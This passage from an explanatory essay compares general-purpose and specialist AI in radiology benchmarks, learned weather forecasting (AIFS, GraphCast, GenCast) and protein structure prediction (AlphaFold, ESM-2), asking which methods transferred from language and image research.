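*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested radiologists, trainees and general-purpose models on 50 difficult cases. For each case, they saw one image and had to name a single diagnosis. The radiologists scored 83% and the trainees 45%. The best model, GPT-5, scored 30%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 29%. Three months later, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% on the same private cases, according to CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. With so few cases, its six-point lead over the trainees could easily be luck, but its 22-point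 gain over Gemini 2.5 Pro probably isn't.

The lab's second version has 200 cases and takes confidence into account. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. Suppose two readers each get 100 cases right with full confidence, at ten points a case. The first is confidently wrong on the other 100 and scores zero overall. The second says "I don't know" on 60 of them, is confidently wrong on 40, and scores 600. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. In plain accuracy, Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists. Much of the remaining gap came from the models' confident wrong answers.

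Other researchers have compared general models with specialist systems:

- Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Diagnosis*, told each model which disease a chest X-ray showed and asked it to choose the square of a grid where the disease was most visible.
- Florea, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner*, asked multiple-choice questions about mammograms, and took the specialists' scores from other work.
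- Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, simulated a British radiology exam in which candidates describe 25 abnormal X-rays. They work for Harrison.ai, which makes the specialist model.

| Test | General model | Specialist system | Human standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gosai and colleagues, locating disease | 49.7% (GPT-5) | 59.9% | 80.1% (radiologists) |
| Florea and colleagues, mammograms | 52–64% (GPT-5) | over 80% | not tested |
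| Mall and colleagues, mock exam | 44.6 of 125 (GPT-5.4) | 74.8 of 125 | 73.2 of 125 (average pass mark) |

The specialists won in every row, but some of the comparisons favored them. The specialist in the first row, an ordinary image-recognition network, had trained on images from the same collection as the test images. Mall and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off and limited Claude Opus 4.7 to 100 tokens per answer, and they used a language model to grade the exam. The gap was much smaller on multiple-choice diagnosis questions, where their model scored 82.0% and GPT-5.4 scored 77.6%. GPT-5.4 did slightly better than their model on questions about left and right.

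General models are nevertheless improving at this work. GPT-4 found the right square 39.1% of the time, about 11 points less than GPT-5. On mammogram questions, Florea and colleagues report that GPT-5 beat the older GPT-4o by 10 to 40%, but its scores of 52 to 64% were far below the 95% it averaged on written medical licensing exams. If the narrow view were right, we would not expect such gains on scans. However, the newer models may also have trained on many more medical images.

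Harrison.Rad 1.5 was itself built from a language model. The company trained that model further on radiology reports, trained a vision encoder on about six million pairs of images and reports, and then taught the combined system to answer questions. This looks like weight transfer, but Mall and colleagues did not train a version without the language model, so nobody can tell how much of its lead comes from the medical data. Medical training doesn't guarantee an advantage. Google's MedGemma located disease 17.7% of the time, compared with 17.6% for Gemma 3, the general model Google built it on.

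### Answering without the scan

A model can do well on questions about a scan without using the scan, much as the driving model answered questions without images. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight downloadable systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. A medical language model that received no images got 55.3% right, a higher score than two models that did. It scored 91.8% on a group of questions where the disease asked about was always present, so a program that always answered yes would have scored 100%.

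*Balanced accuracy* removes this advantage. It is the average of the success rates on cases with the disease and cases without it, so a program that always gives the same answer scores 50%. On questions about whether a finding was present, the highest balanced accuracy was 68.5%, from a simple classifier attached to a vision network trained on X-rays, with no language model. The VLMs that made real use of the image scored between 62% and 68.5%. On a separate set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored 50% to 73%.

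The strongest commercial models have a similar weakness. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested nine of them on medical images before and after researchers erased the abnormality. The models answered 83% to 89% of questions correctly when the abnormality was visible, but they still reported it in 41% (Gemini 4 Argon) to 62% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of images after it was erased. In further checks under six conditions, these models reported 37% to 66% of the erased abnormalities, while MedScope-4B, a small specialist model, reported 7.4%.

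General models probably fail because they rely too much on what usually appears in such images. The task itself seems possible for a model of this kind, since MedScope-4B did about as well as the large models when the abnormality was visible. General knowledge helps a model name a rare disease, but it can also lead the model to report a tumour that isn't there.

### Weather

A conventional weather forecast begins with an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. A supercomputer then solves the equations for how air, heat and moisture move. In a learned model, a neural network trained on past weather replaces that calculation:

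X(t + 6 hours) = f(X(t), X(t − 6 hours))

The network's input lists the temperature, wind, humidity and other quantities at every point on a grid. To forecast ten days ahead, the software runs the network 40 times, feeding each result into the next run.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs one of the world's leading physics-based models, has also built a learned model called AIFS. The paper *AIFS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes how an encoder compresses a grid of weather data, a transformer processes the result, and a decoder converts the output back into weather data. Each location in the transformer draws on information from a limited window of other locations, whereas a word in a language model can draw on all the words before it.

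AIFS learned entirely from weather records, without any text. It trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, from 1979 to 2018. At one snapshot every six hours, that is about 58,000 examples. AIFS predicts six quantities at 13 heights for each of roughly half a million grid points, so every example contains about 40 million numbers.

Transformers are common in these models but not essential. *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate* (2024) describes three designs. AIFS and Huawei's Pangu-Weather both use transformers. Pangu-Weather's is a type taken from image recognition that divides the weather map into small patches. Google DeepMind's GraphCast instead uses a graph network, in which points on a mesh repeatedly exchange information with their neighbours.

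GraphCast was one of the models that convinced forecasters. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that it was more accurate than ECMWF's main physics-based forecast on about 90% of 1,380 combinations of quantity, height and forecast length. ECMWF ran its own data-driven system, AIFS, four times a day alongside its physics-based model and made it an official forecast in February 2025. ECMWF reported gains of up to 20% on some measures at the time. The US weather service added a model based on GraphCast that December. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) extends AIFS to the ocean surface and still uses a transformer.

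The learned models are somewhat worse than these scores suggest. When a storm might take either of two paths, a network trained to minimise its average squared error predicts a blurred average of them, like the robot arm that runs into the vase. Learned models also have coarser grids. *MAUSAM* (2025), a comparison of forecasts for the South Asian monsoon, gives a grid spacing of 9 km for ECMWF's most detailed physics-based forecast, while the AIFS grid has a spacing of about 28 km at the equator. One AIFS cell covers roughly ten of the finer ones, so AIFS can miss a local downpour.

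In 2024 Google DeepMind introduced GenCast, which uses diffusion, a method from image generation, to fix the blurring. GenCast turns noise into one possible future state of the weather, then repeats this to get many different forecasts. Forecasters were already producing similar sets by running a physics model 50 times from slightly different starting points. The company reported that GenCast beat ECMWF's set of 50 forecasts on 97% of 1,320 measures.

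AI weather forecasting still relies on physics-based models. ECMWF made ERA5 by combining observations with a physics-based model, and AIFS gets its starting conditions from such a model.

### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts it from the sequence of amino acids, and successive versions have used methods from other branches of AI.

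The original AlphaFold of 2018 relied mainly on convolutional networks, the type that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. AlphaFold 2 switched to attention, the central operation of the transformer. AlphaFold 2 compares a protein with related ones from other species. If the amino acids at positions 30 and 85 tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one requires a matching change in the other. Attention lets the network weigh such connections between any two positions, however far apart in the chain. In CASP14, a 2020 contest to predict structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published, AlphaFold 2 won by a wide margin. DeepMind has since helped put more than 200 million predicted structures in a public database, according to *AI-Driven Deep Learning Techniques in Protein Structure Prediction*.

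*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the next version of AlphaFold, which places atoms by diffusion. During training, noise is added to the three-dimensional positions of all atoms except hydrogen, rather than to pixels as in image generation, and a transformer learns to remove it.

The survey *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2* points out that AlphaFold 3's new structure module abandoned almost everything people thought had made AlphaFold 2 successful. AlphaFold 2 described a protein by the orientation of each amino acid and the angles of its side chains. That description doesn't fit a drug molecule, which has no amino acids. According to *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction*,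 working directly with atoms removes this problem and lets one model handle proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules together. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3* also describes a simpler network for comparing pairs of positions, introduced at the same time, so not every improvement can be attributed to diffusion.

Protein language models borrow even more directly from text. Meta's ESM-2, from 2022, treats a protein as a sentence written in amino acids. Training hides some of them and adjusts the network to maximise

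Σ log p(xᵢ | the visible amino acids)

over the hidden positions i. Google had introduced this fill-in-the-blank method for text with its language model BERT in 2018. A random guess among 20 amino acids is right 5% of the time. To do much better, the network has to learn which combinations occur in working proteins, and this reveals something about their shape. Meta's ESMFold uses what ESM-2 learned to predict structures without first searching for related proteins. It is faster than AlphaFold 2 but on average less accurate.

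### Shared methods, separate models

In biology and weather, methods carried over from language and image research, but trained language models did not. ESM-2 learned nothing from English, and AIFS has never read a weather report. In radiology, developers also reuse the trained models. The cases therefore support different conclusions:

| Case | What came from language or image models | Which view it favours |
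|---|---|---|
| Number of radiologists | Nothing that employment figures can isolate | Neutral |
| General models reading difficult scans | The whole trained model | Transfer view, with doubts about training data |
| Yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays | A language model, which gave no advantage over a vision-only classifier | Narrow view |
| Weather models that predict a single future | A transformer in some, none in GraphCast | Neutral |
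| GenCast and AlphaFold 3 | Diffusion | Transfer view, for methods |
| AlphaFold 2 and protein language models | Attention or a training objective from text | Transfer view, for methods |

A defender of the narrow view could fairly object that the advances in the last row are old. The transformer dates from 2017, and AlphaFold 2 won its contest two years before ChatGPT existed and would probably have won even if nobody had ever released a chatbot. No result here suggests that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 improved AIFS or AlphaFold. Diffusion is a more recent example. Image generators that use it became popular in 2022, and GenCast and AlphaFold 3, which also use it, appeared in 2024.

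Weather forecasting and protein research also had good data and clear tests, which let researchers quickly find out which borrowed methods work. The ERA5 dataset covers the whole planet for decades in one consistent format, and researchers can check each forecast against the next day's weather. Biologists had collected about 170,000 measured protein structures in a public archive by 2020, and their contest tested every method on proteins whose shapes the entrants could not look up. Radiology has plenty of images, but many of its labels come from written reports. Lotfinia and colleagues also showed that a program that always outputs "yes" could get a perfect score on some questions.

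Robots that handle objects have less data than any of these fields, and someone usually has to watch the robot or write a special program to check whether it succeeded. Fast progress on proteins is therefore a weak reason to expect fast progress on robot hands. Self-driving is more like weather forecasting, at least in predicting traffic, because a car's sensors record what other road users did a few seconds later.
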